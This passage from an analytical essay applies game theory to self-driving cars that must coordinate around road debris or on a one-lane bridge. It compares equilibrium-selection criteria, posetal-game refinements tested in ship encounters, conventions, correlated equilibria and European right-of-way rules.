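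Bernheim's objection is more practical. He argues that even a technique that always isolated a single equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, and would describe real behaviour only if people already regarded that equilibrium as the obvious one. Engineers, unlike economists studying people, could build the technique into every car. Two cars that used it, and knew this about each other, would then avoid the crash, because the shared technique would give them the knowledge of each other's expectations that Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires.

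### Asking what "we" should do

In the circular reasoning about the debris, each car tries to work out what it should do given what the other will do. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) examines theories in which players instead ask, "What should *we* do?" Philosophers call this team reasoning. A player looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and then does its part.

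The strongest motivation for team reasoning comes from a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get a good payoff if both choose high, a smaller one if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. The left/right game is a Hi-Lo game when the right-hand pass is faster. Each vehicle then gets 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left, and 0 if they collide.

In experiments, the overwhelming majority of people choose high, which here means keeping right, and keeping left seems absurd. But Gold and Sugden point out that no valid chain of reasoning leads from common knowledge of rationality to keeping right. Each car's best choice is whichever one the other car makes. The cars have identical interests in this game, and one equilibrium is better for both, so if step 3 holds even here, conflict between the cars cannot be the source of the ambiguity.

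Car A has no information about car B's choice, but it cannot justify keeping right by treating B's left and right as equally likely. Under that assumption, keeping right is worth 1 on average and keeping left is worth one half, so A would keep right. Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that if this reasoning were valid, B could follow it too and foresee that A will keep right. B would then certainly keep right, which contradicts the assumption that it is equally likely to do either.

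Caring about each other doesn't help the players either. In Hi-Lo, both players always get the same payoff, so any weighted average of their payoffs leaves the table unchanged, as Gold and Colman note. In the debris game, complete altruism adds an equilibrium. Suppose X cares only about Y's payoff and Y only about X's. If Y stays, Y gets 3 whatever X does, and if X moves, X gets 6 whatever Y does. Neither player then has a reason to leave Move/Stay, and the two original equilibria remain.

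Team reasoning solves Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden's version requires common knowledge that each player thinks of the pair as a single agent, that both want the same thing for the pair, and that one combination of actions is uniquely best by that standard. Both cars keeping right is uniquely best, so each keeps right without first predicting what the other will do.

This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it requires an additional premise. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone could show that rationality requires people to identify with a group, and they think morality offers a more promising basis. The difficulty is smaller for cars, because designers could program them to reason as a team.

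Even so, team reasoning does not settle which action each car should take at the debris, because neither equilibrium is clearly best for the pair. It can rule out the crash and Move/Stay, which are inefficient, but each car controls only its own action, and each of its two actions belongs to one of the two equilibria that remain.

The cars might add up their payoffs. The published numbers give 6 + 6 = 12 for Move/Pass and 7 + 3 = 10 for Accelerate/Stay, so Y should pass. If we correct the misprinted 3 to 5, both totals are 12 and the outcomes tie again. Either way, the sums mean little, because one car's ordinal utilities cannot be compared with another's. Gold and Sugden do not try to say what a team should do when no single option is best. Designers could supply a common objective, such as the shortest total delay, but both cars would have to know that they shared it. That objective would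 not follow from the preferences in their separate specifications.

### Two copies of the same software

Another objection is that if both cars run the same program, each can find out what the other will do by running the program on the other's inputs. Human drivers cannot do this, so perhaps the argument applies only to them.

X and Y have different specifications, but the objection can be tested on cars that are alike. Both equilibria remain if X's lower two rules are put in Y's order. The cars then have the same software and ranking of rules, but they still have different roles, because one is blocked and the other is oncoming. A program can have a separate instruction for each role, such as "if blocked, stay" and "if oncoming, accelerate". A blocked car that knows the oncoming car runs the same program can look up what that car will do, so the two coordinate. They would coordinate equally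 well if the program instead had blocked cars pass and oncoming cars move.

Identical code therefore helps at the debris, but the programmer still has to decide which pair of instructions to write, and the utilities support both. Suppose the programmer tries to avoid this decision by having each car compute the other's action and respond optimally. Y's program then simulates X's, which simulates Y's, and the computation never ends. To stop it, the programmer must specify an action for one of the roles, which selects an equilibrium.

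The case is harder when the cars have the same role. Imagine two identical cars that arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment, at the same speed and distance. Each can wait or go:

| | Car B waits | Car B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A waits** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Car A goes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are the same as in the renumbered debris game, but now the program receives the same inputs in both cars. Unless it uses random numbers, it must give both the same instruction, so they will both wait or both go. Neither outcome is an equilibrium. If both wait, they face the same problem a moment later. Independent random numbers would sometimes make one car go while the other waits, but would sometimes send both onto the bridge.

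Symmetry is a problem on the bridge because each equilibrium requires the cars to act differently. The left/right game is just as symmetric, but each of its equilibria requires both cars to do the same thing, so a program that always keeps left works. Identical software can coordinate cars if their situations differ or if they need to act alike, and neither is true on the bridge.

Each car must also know that the other runs the same program and receive matching information about the road. If one car measures the bridge as slightly closer and the other measures a tie, the program may choose incompatible actions for them.

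### A collision with a different cause

Such disagreements about the facts can cause crashes even without multiple equilibria. In the yellow-light example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, car X wrongly expects the light to turn red, while car Y correctly expects it to stay yellow. Both cars rank safety first, lawfulness second and performance third.

X believes that the cars are playing this game, with X's payoff first:

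| X's table: red is imminent | Y slows | Y keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **X slows** | 6, 6 | 2, 0 |
| **X keeps going** | 3, 6 | 3, 3 |

Each 3 should again be a 5, but the correction changes none of the comparisons. If X slows, Y gets 6 by slowing and 0 by continuing. If X continues, Y gets 6 by slowing and 3 by continuing. Slowing is therefore better for Y whatever X does. X expects Y to slow, so X slows too, because slowing gives it 6 and running the red light gives it 3. The only equilibrium is for both cars to slow.

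Y believes that they are playing a different game:

| Y's table: yellow will last | Y slows | Y keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **X slows** | 6, 6 | 2, 0 |
| **X keeps going** | 7, 6 | 7, 7 |

X now does better by keeping going whatever Y does, because it gets 7 instead of 6 or 2. Y expects X to keep going, so Y also keeps going, which gives it 7 instead of the 6 it would get by slowing. Again there is only one equilibrium, but this time both cars cross.

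X therefore slows while Y keeps going, and they collide. In both tables, this outcome has the lowest payoff for each car, 2 for X and 0 for Y. The payoffs would fit Y following X, since the cars collide only when X slows and Y does not.

Each car could work out the other's best action from its own table without considering what the other expected, so neither faced circular reasoning. Each would have been right if the table had been right. Better perception would prevent this crash, because if both cars correctly predicted the light, they would share Y's table and both would cross. Even if they shared X's mistake, both would slow down safely. At the debris, however, the cars already agree about the road, so better sensors would leave them with the same two equilibria.

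The yellow-light crash could also be avoided without correcting X's prediction. If Y knew that X expected a red light, Y would expect X to slow and would slow too, to get 6 instead of 0. If X knew what Y expected, X would expect Y to keep going and would run what it thought was a red light to avoid being hit. If both cars learned of the disagreement and adjusted this way, X would keep going and Y would slow, which is safe in both tables.

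## Whether the utilities can be made to pick one equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten's criteria for selecting an equilibrium rely on the payoffs, so manufacturers could program the same criterion into every car. In the debris example, the cars would have to use it to choose between Move/Pass and Accelerate/Stay.

The published payoffs, with X's first, are 6 and 6 at Move/Pass, 7 and 3 at Accelerate/Stay, 6 and 3 at Move/Stay, and 0 and 0 in a crash. Y's 3 should be 5, so most of the calculations below need doing twice.

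### Payoff dominance and the largest total

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if, compared with every other equilibrium, it is better for at least one player and worse for none. In the left/right game, both cars keeping right is payoff-dominant when the right-hand pass is faster. At the debris, X does better at Accelerate/Stay and Y does better at Move/Pass, so neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant. Changing the payoffs would not make either one dominant as long as both remain efficient, because if one were dominant, the other would be inefficient.

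Adding up the payoffs favours Move/Pass by 12 to 10, or gives a tie after the correction, but the result depends on how each car's utilities are scaled. Multiplying all of X's utilities by four doesn't change X's choices, even between gambles, because the relative sizes of the differences stay the same. But the totals become 30 for Move/Pass and 31 for Accelerate/Stay, so the sum now favours Accelerate/Stay.

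Engineers add up payoffs anyway, which is defensible if a single designer has written every car's costs in the same units. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) define the social cost of an outcome as the sum of the players' individual costs. They note that driving games have many equilibria and that finding the one with the lowest social cost often takes too much computation, so they study how bad the others can be. They measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any outcome. Treating cars as competitors for patches of road at particular moments, they prove upper limits on this ratio. They also report that the equilibria their simulated cars learned were highly efficient in every scenario they tried.

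If all the equilibria are nearly equally good, it hardly matters which one the cars play, but it still matters that they play the same one. The limits apply only to equilibria, so they don't cover a crash between a car following Move/Pass and one following Accelerate/Stay.

### Risk dominance

Another of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria, risk dominance, compares equilibria by how much each player would lose by abandoning them alone. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses.

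| Equilibrium | X's loss from switching alone | Y's loss from switching alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move/Pass** | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 18 |
| **Accelerate/Stay** | 7 − 6 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |

Move/Pass wins 18 to 3. If Y gets 5 for staying, Y's losses become 1 and 5, and Move/Pass wins only 6 to 5.

The product is shorthand for reasoning about beliefs. X does best to keep its speed if it estimates the probability that Y will pass at one seventh or more. Y does best to pass if it estimates the probability that X will keep its speed at one half or more. Neither car knows the other's estimate, so Harsanyi and Selten have each car treat all possible estimates as equally likely. Y's estimate is then above one half in half of the cases, so X expects Y to pass with probability one half. That is more than one seventh, so X keeps its speed. X's estimate is above one seventh in six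 sevenths of the cases, so Y expects X to keep its speed with probability six sevenths. That is more than one half, so Y passes. In a game of this size, this reasoning always leads both cars to the equilibrium with the larger product, unless the products are equal.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the risk-dominant choice as roughly the best response to a uniform belief. The description is only approximate. If each car gave the other's two actions equal chances, then with the corrected payoffs X would keep its speed and Y would stay, which is not an equilibrium.

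Risk dominance has an advantage over total utility because it doesn't require comparing X's utilities with Y's. Multiplying X's utilities by four multiplies both products of deviation losses by four, so the larger product still belongs to the same equilibrium.

The criterion is less attractive in what it rewards. Rearranging the products shows that it gives priority to the car with the larger ratio of what it gains by being bold when the other is cautious to what it loses by crashing instead of being cautious. This ratio is 3/3 for Y, or one fifth after the correction, and one sixth for X. So a car can get priority either because it has a lot to gain or because its utilities penalize a crash only lightly. A manufacturer whose cars had utilities that rated a crash as only slightly worse than a delay would win most of these encounters. So would one that merely published such utilities, as long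 as other cars treated them as true.

Risk dominance can also conflict with payoff dominance. If a hare in the stag hunt is worth 1.5 instead of 1, both hunters still prefer to share a stag worth 2, but hunting hare is risk-dominant by 2.25 to 0.25. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in 1988, and Harsanyi reversed this in 1995. Van Damme observes that the properties theorists want from a solution easily conflict, and he expects the search for a universal solution to continue. The dispute doesn't affect the debris game, where payoff dominance doesn't select an equilibrium, but it does mean that two manufacturers told to "use the rational criterion" might not apply the same one.

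### Support from noise and from evolution

Two lines of research gave economists independent reasons to take risk dominance seriously. The first starts from the observation that players never know the payoffs exactly. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two actions, this uncertainty can select one equilibrium where exact knowledge could not. As the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

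A version of the debris game shows how this can happen. In the original game, X's gain *g* from accelerating past a waiting car is 1. Suppose instead that *g* varies from road to road. If there is a sharp bend just beyond the debris, *g* is negative and X keeps its speed whatever Y does.

1. If Y measures *g* as slightly below zero, it thinks X has probably measured a negative number too. Y therefore expects X to keep its speed, and passes.
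2. If X measures *g* as slightly above zero, it knows there is a fair chance that Y got a negative reading and will pass. A tiny gain isn't worth that chance of a crash, so X keeps its speed here as well.
3. Y can now count on X at slightly higher readings than before, so Y passes at slightly higher readings, and so X keeps its speed at higher ones still.

The process spreads Move/Pass to larger and larger values of *g* until *g* reaches 6, where the two products are equal. The original game is well within this range. With Y's payoff corrected, the process stops at 1.2, and the original game is only just within the range.

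This looks promising for self-driving cars, whose sensors make small errors. But the cars would have to agree on the range of possible roads and on how the errors are distributed, and the smaller the errors, the more steps of reasoning they would need. Real planners also compare far more than two trajectories. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. The outcome is still unique as the errors shrink to zero, but it may depend on fine details of their distribution. If it does, two manufacturers with different sensors would need to know a good deal about each other's errors.

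The second line of research assumes that players learn by trial and error instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed in 1993 that if members of a large population mostly respond optimally to what others have been doing, but occasionally make mistakes, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. Mistakes can push a population out of either equilibrium, but it takes more of them to push it out of the risk-dominant one. Suppose that oncoming cars usually accelerate and blocked cars usually stay. If a seventh of the blocked cars pass by mistake, oncoming cars do better to keep their speed, and the population shifts to the opposite pattern, in which oncoming cars keep their speed and blocked cars pass. To shift it back, half of the oncoming cars would have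 to accelerate by mistake. After the correction, the figures are one seventh and one sixth, so the two patterns are almost equally easy to leave.

These models predict which habit would form on a road where the same encounter happened repeatedly. X and Y can't use the prediction at their first meeting unless each believes the other will act on it.

### The mixed equilibrium

The equilibrium in which both cars randomise has one attraction, which is that nobody has to decide which car deserves priority. With the published payoffs, X accelerates half the time and Y passes one time in seven, so the four outcomes occur with these frequencies:

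| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| **X moves** | 6 in 14 | 1 in 14 |
| **X accelerates** | 6 in 14 | 1 in 14 |

The cars crash in one encounter in fourteen and gain nothing from the risk, since their average utilities of 6 and 3 are the same as at Move/Stay, where they never crash.

Correcting Y's payoff lowers the crash rate to 1 in 42 by changing X's behaviour. X now accelerates one time in six instead of one time in two, while Y still passes one time in seven, because each car's probabilities depend on the other car's utilities.

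A designer might object that 0 is far too high a payoff for a crash. If a crash is worth −1,000 to each car and the other payoffs stay as corrected, the crash rate falls to about one in a million. But both cars are then cautious about 998 times in 1,000, so randomising is nearly the same as playing Move/Stay. Neither specification determines whether the crash payoff should be 0 or −1,000.

### Rankings without sizes

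The main objection to all these criteria except payoff dominance is that they require numerical utilities, but the specifications of Phan-Minh and colleagues only rank outcomes.

So take another set of numbers with the same order. Let X get 0 for a crash, 4 for keeping its speed and 7 for accelerating past a waiting car. Let Y get 0 for a crash, 5 for staying and 6 for passing safely. Each car ranks every outcome as before, but the products are now very different:

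| Equilibrium | X's loss | Y's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move/Pass** | 4 − 0 = 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 4 |
| **Accelerate/Stay** | 7 − 4 = 3 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 15 |

Accelerate/Stay is now risk-dominant. The rules have not changed, so neither result tells the cars anything about what their designers wanted.

A criterion that uses only each car's ranking of the outcomes can't consistently choose between the equilibrium in which X is bold and the one in which Y is bold, because the rankings are symmetric. If each car's outcomes are numbered from 0 to 2, as in the earlier comparison with other games, swapping the cars along with their cautious and bold actions leaves the table unchanged. A criterion that picked the equilibrium in which Y is bold would therefore have to pick the one in which X is bold after the swap. To choose consistently, it has to use something else, such as the sizes of the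 payoffs or the fact that only one car is blocked.

Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, represent a game by a point for each combination of actions, with an arrow from one point to another wherever one player would prefer to make that switch alone. The graph of the debris game is a symmetric square. Two arrows lead out of Move/Stay and two lead out of the crash, and two arrive at each of Move/Pass and Accelerate/Stay. Biggar and Shames show that such a graph is enough to identify strict equilibria and dominated strategies. The debris game has two strict equilibria and no dominated strategy.

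The same limit applies to planners that search for the peak of a single function. Van Damme defines an ordinal potential as a score for outcomes that rises whenever a player improves its own payoff by switching alone. According to Zanardi and colleagues, driving games often have a potential, which guarantees that cars will reach an equilibrium if they keep making improvements one at a time. In the debris game, the crash could score 0, Move/Stay 1, Move/Pass 2 and Accelerate/Stay 3, but swapping the last two scores would work equally well. Both equilibria are peaks, and the players' rankings do not determine which is higher.

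Designers could supply the missing sizes. They would have to decide, for example, what chance of a crash a car should accept to save ten seconds, and a manufacturer would be uncomfortable publishing that number. Each car would also need accurate values for the other's payoffs. With the corrected payoffs, the margin is only 6 to 5. If X actually gains 1.3 by accelerating but Y uses 1 for X's gain, X computes 6 against 6.5 and accelerates, while Y computes 6 against 5 and passes. They crash, even though both used risk dominance and Y's error was small.

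The cars can also crash with perfect information if they use different criteria, even when either criterion would be safe if both used it. Suppose X's published utilities are multiplied by four and Y's are unchanged. X accelerates if it chooses the equilibrium with the larger total utility, because 31 is greater than 30, while Y passes if it uses risk dominance.

People don't reliably share a criterion either. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment with a coordination game in which one of two strict equilibria was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy. Random pairs of such subjects would fail to coordinate about half the time. Unlike the experimenters, programmers can enforce a criterion, but then the cars coordinate because the programmers agreed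 on it, and they could have agreed on either equilibrium directly.

### Adding detail to the specifications

If the rankings contain too little information to pick an equilibrium, the natural remedy is to add more. Phan-Minh suggested in his thesis that new rules might lead the cars to one of the two equilibria. There is now a theory of what such additions can achieve.

*Posetal Games* (2021) studies games whose players rank their goals only partially ("poset" is short for "partially ordered set"). Each player scores outcomes on several metrics, such as clearance from other vehicles. It prefers one outcome to another if the first is better on some metric, and if every metric on which it is worse ranks below a metric on which it is better. Some outcomes therefore cannot be compared. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh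 and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision comes first, while keeping a good clearance and staying inside the marked area both come second, with no order between them. A robot can squeeze past inside the area, with little clearance, or swing wide outside it. Either is better than a collision, but neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

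A combination of actions is an equilibrium in a posetal game if no player can get a strictly better outcome by switching alone. Switching to an incomparable outcome doesn't count as an improvement, so preferences that leave outcomes incomparable tend to produce many equilibria. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) cites an earlier result that, under certain conditions, the equilibria of such a game are all those that result from completing the players' preferences in every possible way.

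A refinement makes preferences more specific while keeping every strict preference that a player already has. Lercher and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Rank one metric above another where there was no order between them.
- Merge two unranked metrics into one score that rises with each of them.
- Add new metrics below all the existing ones, so that they only break ties.

Refining preferences can remove equilibria but never add them. If a combination of actions was not an equilibrium before the refinement, some player had a strictly better alternative. The refinement keeps that strict preference, so the combination is still not an equilibrium.

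Refinement cannot resolve the debris game, because it keeps each car's strict preference for its equilibrium action and so preserves every strict equilibrium. Both equilibria at the debris are strict, so they survive every possible refinement, including the comfort and courtesy rules considered earlier.

Refinement works better when an equilibrium depends on a tie. In the earlier variant where X satisfies its performance rule just by keeping its speed, X is indifferent between its actions if Y stays. If X also has a lowest-priority fuel-economy rule that it breaks by accelerating, it will keep its speed whatever Y does. Accelerate/Stay is then no longer an equilibrium, and Y can safely pass.

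Refinement can also work when a designer has left some objectives unranked. For example, if Y's specification puts safety first but does not rank performance against lawfulness, Y cannot compare passing, which makes progress, with staying, which is lawful, when X keeps its speed. Move/Pass and Accelerate/Stay are then both equilibria, but Move/Pass is not strict. Refining the specification to rank lawfulness above performance would remove Move/Pass, while the opposite ranking would make it strict. Y's manufacturer ranked performance above lawfulness, so no further refinement can remove the ambiguity.

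The remaining option is to reverse a preference that one of the cars already has. Putting law above progress for Y leaves only Accelerate/Stay, but it also strands Y behind the debris even when the road is empty. A narrower rule, ranked just below safety, would avoid this by forbidding Y to enter the oncoming lane while another car is close. Y would then wait for X and pass afterwards. But a rule for X against accelerating towards a blocked car, ranked in the same place, would remove Accelerate/Stay instead and let Y go first. Either rule would work alone, and the original specifications give no reason to prefer one, so whoever writes the rule has to choose, as legislators do when they write a right-of-way law.

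### Counting equilibria at sea

Lercher and colleagues tested how far refinement narrows the choice of equilibrium in simulated encounters between ships. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea cover ships in pairs. When two ships' paths cross, for example, one must give way by visibly changing course, and the other must stand on, keeping its course and speed. With three ships, one may have to give way to the second and stand on for the third, and be unable to do both. The rules put avoiding a collision above these duties, but they don't rank giving way against standing on.

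Lercher and colleagues automatically derive each ship's legal preferences from this partial ranking. A ship may refine these preferences with its own goals but may not override them. In effect, every ship must accept the reversal that Y would need and always rank its own progress below the law. If that were enough to determine which ship takes which action, each encounter should have had a single equilibrium.

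The study covered seven encounters with two to four ships. Each ship chose a complete trajectory from a finite set before the encounter began, and a computer checked every combination. In one encounter, the "triangle", three power-driven ships approach one another so that each must give way to one ship and stand on for the other. Each ship had 41 trajectories to choose from, which makes 68,921 combinations.

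| Preferences in the triangle | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Legal rules only | 102 |
| Each ship also wants to reach its goal by a short, fast route | 17 |
| One ship, Bravo, also ranks giving way above standing on | 11 |
| Another ship, Charlie, also ranks standing on above giving way | 6 |

Each set of equilibria is a subset of the one before it, as the theorem requires. The first drop in size is large because the legal metrics score all fully compliant trajectories equally, and the ships' own goals then break many of those ties. The next two drops come from ranking duties that the law had left unranked.

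Changing the law had a similar effect. A version of the triangle in which one ship was fishing had 92 legal equilibria. When Lercher and colleagues added a hierarchy that made duties towards less manoeuvrable classes of ship more important, 50 remained. In all 42 that were removed, a power-driven ship had failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

Even so, the triangle encounter never narrowed to one equilibrium. Three of the other encounters had 5, 29 and 43 equilibria after the ships had added their own goals. The ships had graded metrics, detailed trajectories and a common body of law, yet they had more equilibria than the debris game. Two-car encounters with two actions each are much smaller, but these results suggest that the debris game's multiple equilibria are not an artifact of its crude all-or-nothing rules.

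Lercher and colleagues therefore assume that the law also provides a "social metric" for choosing among equilibria. Their metric first minimises the total severity of collisions across all ships, then the total breach of the duties to give way and stand on, with the two kinds of breach put on a common scale. A fixed public rule breaks any remaining ties. This is the largest-total criterion again, except that a regulator makes the comparison between players openly and applies it to breaches of the law instead of private utilities. Lercher and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics would also fit the legal ranking.

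Because the metric is public, the ships can coordinate without revealing their private goals. In one protocol, each ship broadcasts the equilibria of the game as it understands it, and the ships keep only those that everyone proposed. Lercher and colleagues proved that this recovers exactly the true equilibria, as long as no ship attributes to another a strict preference it doesn't have. The ships then apply the social metric to the list. In the triangle, this took 159 messages. Another protocol, in which the ships take turns improving a shared plan, took only about 11 on average. It always reached an equilibrium in the tested encounters, but often not the one that scored best on the metric.

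No ships collided in the seven chosen equilibria, but some breached their duties. In the triangle, all three ships turned to starboard and so failed to stand on. Every alternative that would have satisfied that duty involved a worse failure to give way. Lercher and colleagues could explain every breach this way, although the explanations hold only for the trajectories available to the ships.

Lercher and colleagues also tried to identify ships that ignored the rules. In four trials, one ship headed straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded lawfully. They checked whether that ship's trajectory was a legally acceptable best response to the others' actions, and this identified the offender in three trials. In the fourth, the ship, Bravo, had done nothing illegal, because going straight ahead was its part of the chosen equilibrium. They note that a ship can exploit this by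 pushing the others towards an equilibrium it favours without breaking a rule.

The test has the opposite weakness when vehicles follow different equilibria. If two cars both drive onto the one-lane bridge, both would be at fault under the test because neither has made a best response to the other. Yet either car would have passed the test if the other had waited.

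## Conventions and right-of-way rules

Phan-Minh and colleagues suggested that all self-driving cars could share a convention for encounters like the one at the debris. A convention changes what the cars expect but not their utilities. Suppose X and Y drive in a country where blocked cars always wait. X expects Y to stay, so it accelerates and gets 7 instead of 6. Y expects X to accelerate, so it stays and gets 3 instead of 0. Y still ranks performance above lawfulness, and would pass if it thought X would keep its speed. In a country where oncoming cars always leave room for blocked ones, the same two cars would play Move/Pass.

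Neither car has to be certain what the other will do, but with a more realistic payoff for a crash, X has to be much surer of Y than Y has to be of X. Suppose a crash is worth −1,000 to each car and staying is worth the corrected 5 to Y. Y then waits if it thinks that even one oncoming car in 1,000 will accelerate, but X accelerates only if it thinks that fewer than one blocked car in 1,007 will pass. Blocked cars will therefore readily wait, but the car with priority makes full use of its priority only if it expects almost all of them to do so.

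### Prominence, habits and roles

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. The station was a better place to meet than any other only because people expected each other to think of it.

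Prominence is a weak guide when the stakes are high. In one of Schelling's informal tests, pairs of people won a prize if both named the same side of a coin. Sixteen of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other chose heads. If we paired them at random, they would match about 58 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen by tossing a coin.

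In the debris scenario, each equilibrium stands out for a different reason. Accelerate/Stay is the only one in which nobody breaks the law, and Move/Pass is the only one in which both cars keep moving. Two drivers from the same town might agree on which feature matters more, but a planning program won't account for what stands out unless someone programs it to.

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) examines expectations that rest on experience and defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. Almost everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. A different regularity would have worked as well if everyone had followed it, and all of this is common knowledge. "Blocked cars wait" could be a convention in one region and "oncoming cars leave room" in the next, even though the same features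 of the scene stand out in both.

Lewis was considering situations where people's interests mostly coincide, so he also required that people prefer others to conform. Chicken fails this test because a driver who swerves alone would prefer that the other driver break the habit and swerve too. The debris game comes closer to passing, because X prefers that blocked cars keep to the habit of waiting, and Y, once it is waiting, has no preference about whether X conforms by accelerating.

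A convention that assigns different actions to the two cars also needs a way to tell them apart. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this problem in animals that fight over territory. If the owner always fights and the intruder always retreats, neither gains by behaving differently, even when the territory is worth the same to both and they are equally strong. Ownership here is an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference in role that both sides can recognise but that doesn't affect the payoffs. The reverse rule, in which owners retreat, is just as stable in theory, though biologists find it less plausible.

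One car at the debris is blocked and the other is not. If we consider only how each car ranks the outcomes, this difference is an uncorrelated asymmetry, because both cars have the same pattern of payoffs. With the published numbers, it is partly correlated, because Y gains 3 by being bold against a cautious car and X gains only 1. The identical cars on the one-lane bridge have no such difference, but painting a give-way line at one end would create one.

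A rule based on this asymmetry could make either car wait. Two strangers might both guess the more prominent version of the rule, and a version becomes a convention once drivers come to rely on it.

Programmers can also make agents coordinate without relying on prominence. Cai mentions conventions in which all agents list the combinations of actions in a fixed order and use that order to choose. Suppose both cars list their equilibria alphabetically and play the first one. Accelerate/Stay comes before Move/Pass, so X accelerates and Y waits. If the designers had called X's actions "speed up" and "keep going" instead, Keep going/Pass would come first and Y would pass. Either result is safe as long as both cars use the same names. Cai objects that such schemes require each agent to know a great deal about the others.

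### A signal that both cars can see

A convention can also let the cars take turns. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann described what is now called a correlated equilibrium. Each player observes all or part of a random signal, and its strategy assigns an action to each possible observation. The strategies are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same.

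Suppose both cars consult a shared clock at the moment they detect each other. If the second is even, they play Move/Pass, and if it is odd, they play Accelerate/Stay. To see whether either car would gain by disobeying, compare its payoffs after each signal:

| Signal | Instruction | X obeys / disobeys | Y obeys / disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even second** | X moves, Y passes | 6 / 0 | 6 / 3 |
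| **Odd second** | X accelerates, Y stays | 7 / 6 | 3 / 0 |

Obeying is better in every case, even if Y's payoff of 3 is replaced with 5. The cars never crash, and on average X gets 6.5 and Y gets 4.5. When they randomised independently, X averaged only 6 and Y only 3, and they crashed in one encounter in fourteen.

Even with the clock, somebody has to choose how often each car has priority. The cars would be just as willing to obey if Y had priority for nine seconds in every ten, because obeying is best after each signal, however often that signal occurs.

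Aumann's definition also covers private signals, which tell each player only its own action and can raise payoffs in some games. In one version of chicken, both drivers get 6 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash, while a driver who goes straight past a swerving opponent gets 7 and leaves the opponent with 2. A referee picks one of three equally likely plans: both swerve, only A swerves, or only B swerves. If a driver is told to swerve, the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving yields 4 on average and going straight yields 3.5. Each driver averages 5 under this scheme, compared with 4.5 if they toss a public coin to decide who swerves, because the scheme sometimes has both swerve. In the debris example, neither car does better when both are cautious than in either equilibrium, so keeping the signals private gains nothing.

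Temporary traffic lights at roadworks work like the clock. They alternate the traffic past an obstruction, and drivers obey partly because they expect the other side to be moving when their own light is red. A right-of-way rule uses the layout of the road as the signal, so it needs no equipment, but it assigns priority the same way every time the same layout occurs.

### Which equilibrium the law selects

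Article 12 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, the 1968 treaty better known as the Vienna Convention, closely fits the debris case. A driver who meets oncoming traffic and finds an obstruction in the way "shall slow down and if necessary stop" to let the others pass. In Britain, rule 163 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* advises drivers to give way to oncoming vehicles before passing obstructions on their own side of the road. Section 6 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires drivers passing to the left of an obstacle to let oncoming vehicles through first.

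All three rules require Y to wait, so they select Accelerate/Stay. None of them requires X to accelerate, but X prefers to do so once it expects Y to wait. With the published payoffs, Move/Pass has the larger total and is also risk-dominant, so neither criterion favours the equilibrium that the law selects. Drivers can apply the rules without knowing anyone's payoffs, but because the rules ignore payoffs, a full bus has to wait behind the debris even if the car saves only one second by going first.

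The rules' wording differs in ways that matter to a programmer. Rule 163 uses "should", while the rule on crossing double white lines uses "MUST NOT" and cites legislation. The German rule makes an exception where signs give priority to one direction, so an authority can reverse the default at a particular bottleneck. Austrian law, in JUSLINE's *§ 17 StVO 1960*, permits passing only if it neither endangers nor obstructs other road users, especially oncoming ones.

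The treaty's definition of "give way", in Article 1 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, is more lenient. A driver must not proceed if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. Y's manoeuvre doesn't require X to change speed if X was going to keep its speed, but it might force X to brake hard if X was about to accelerate. Whether Y may pass under this definition therefore depends on how likely X is to accelerate, which is the question the convention was supposed to settle. Article 12 avoids the problem at the debris by requiring the blocked driver to let the other pass.

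Legislators have also used the opposite solution. When one car overtakes another travelling in the same direction, the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires the slower driver not to accelerate, and the StVO has a similar rule. These rules restrain the car with a clear road to protect the one that has pulled out. Applied to oncoming traffic, this principle would select Move/Pass.

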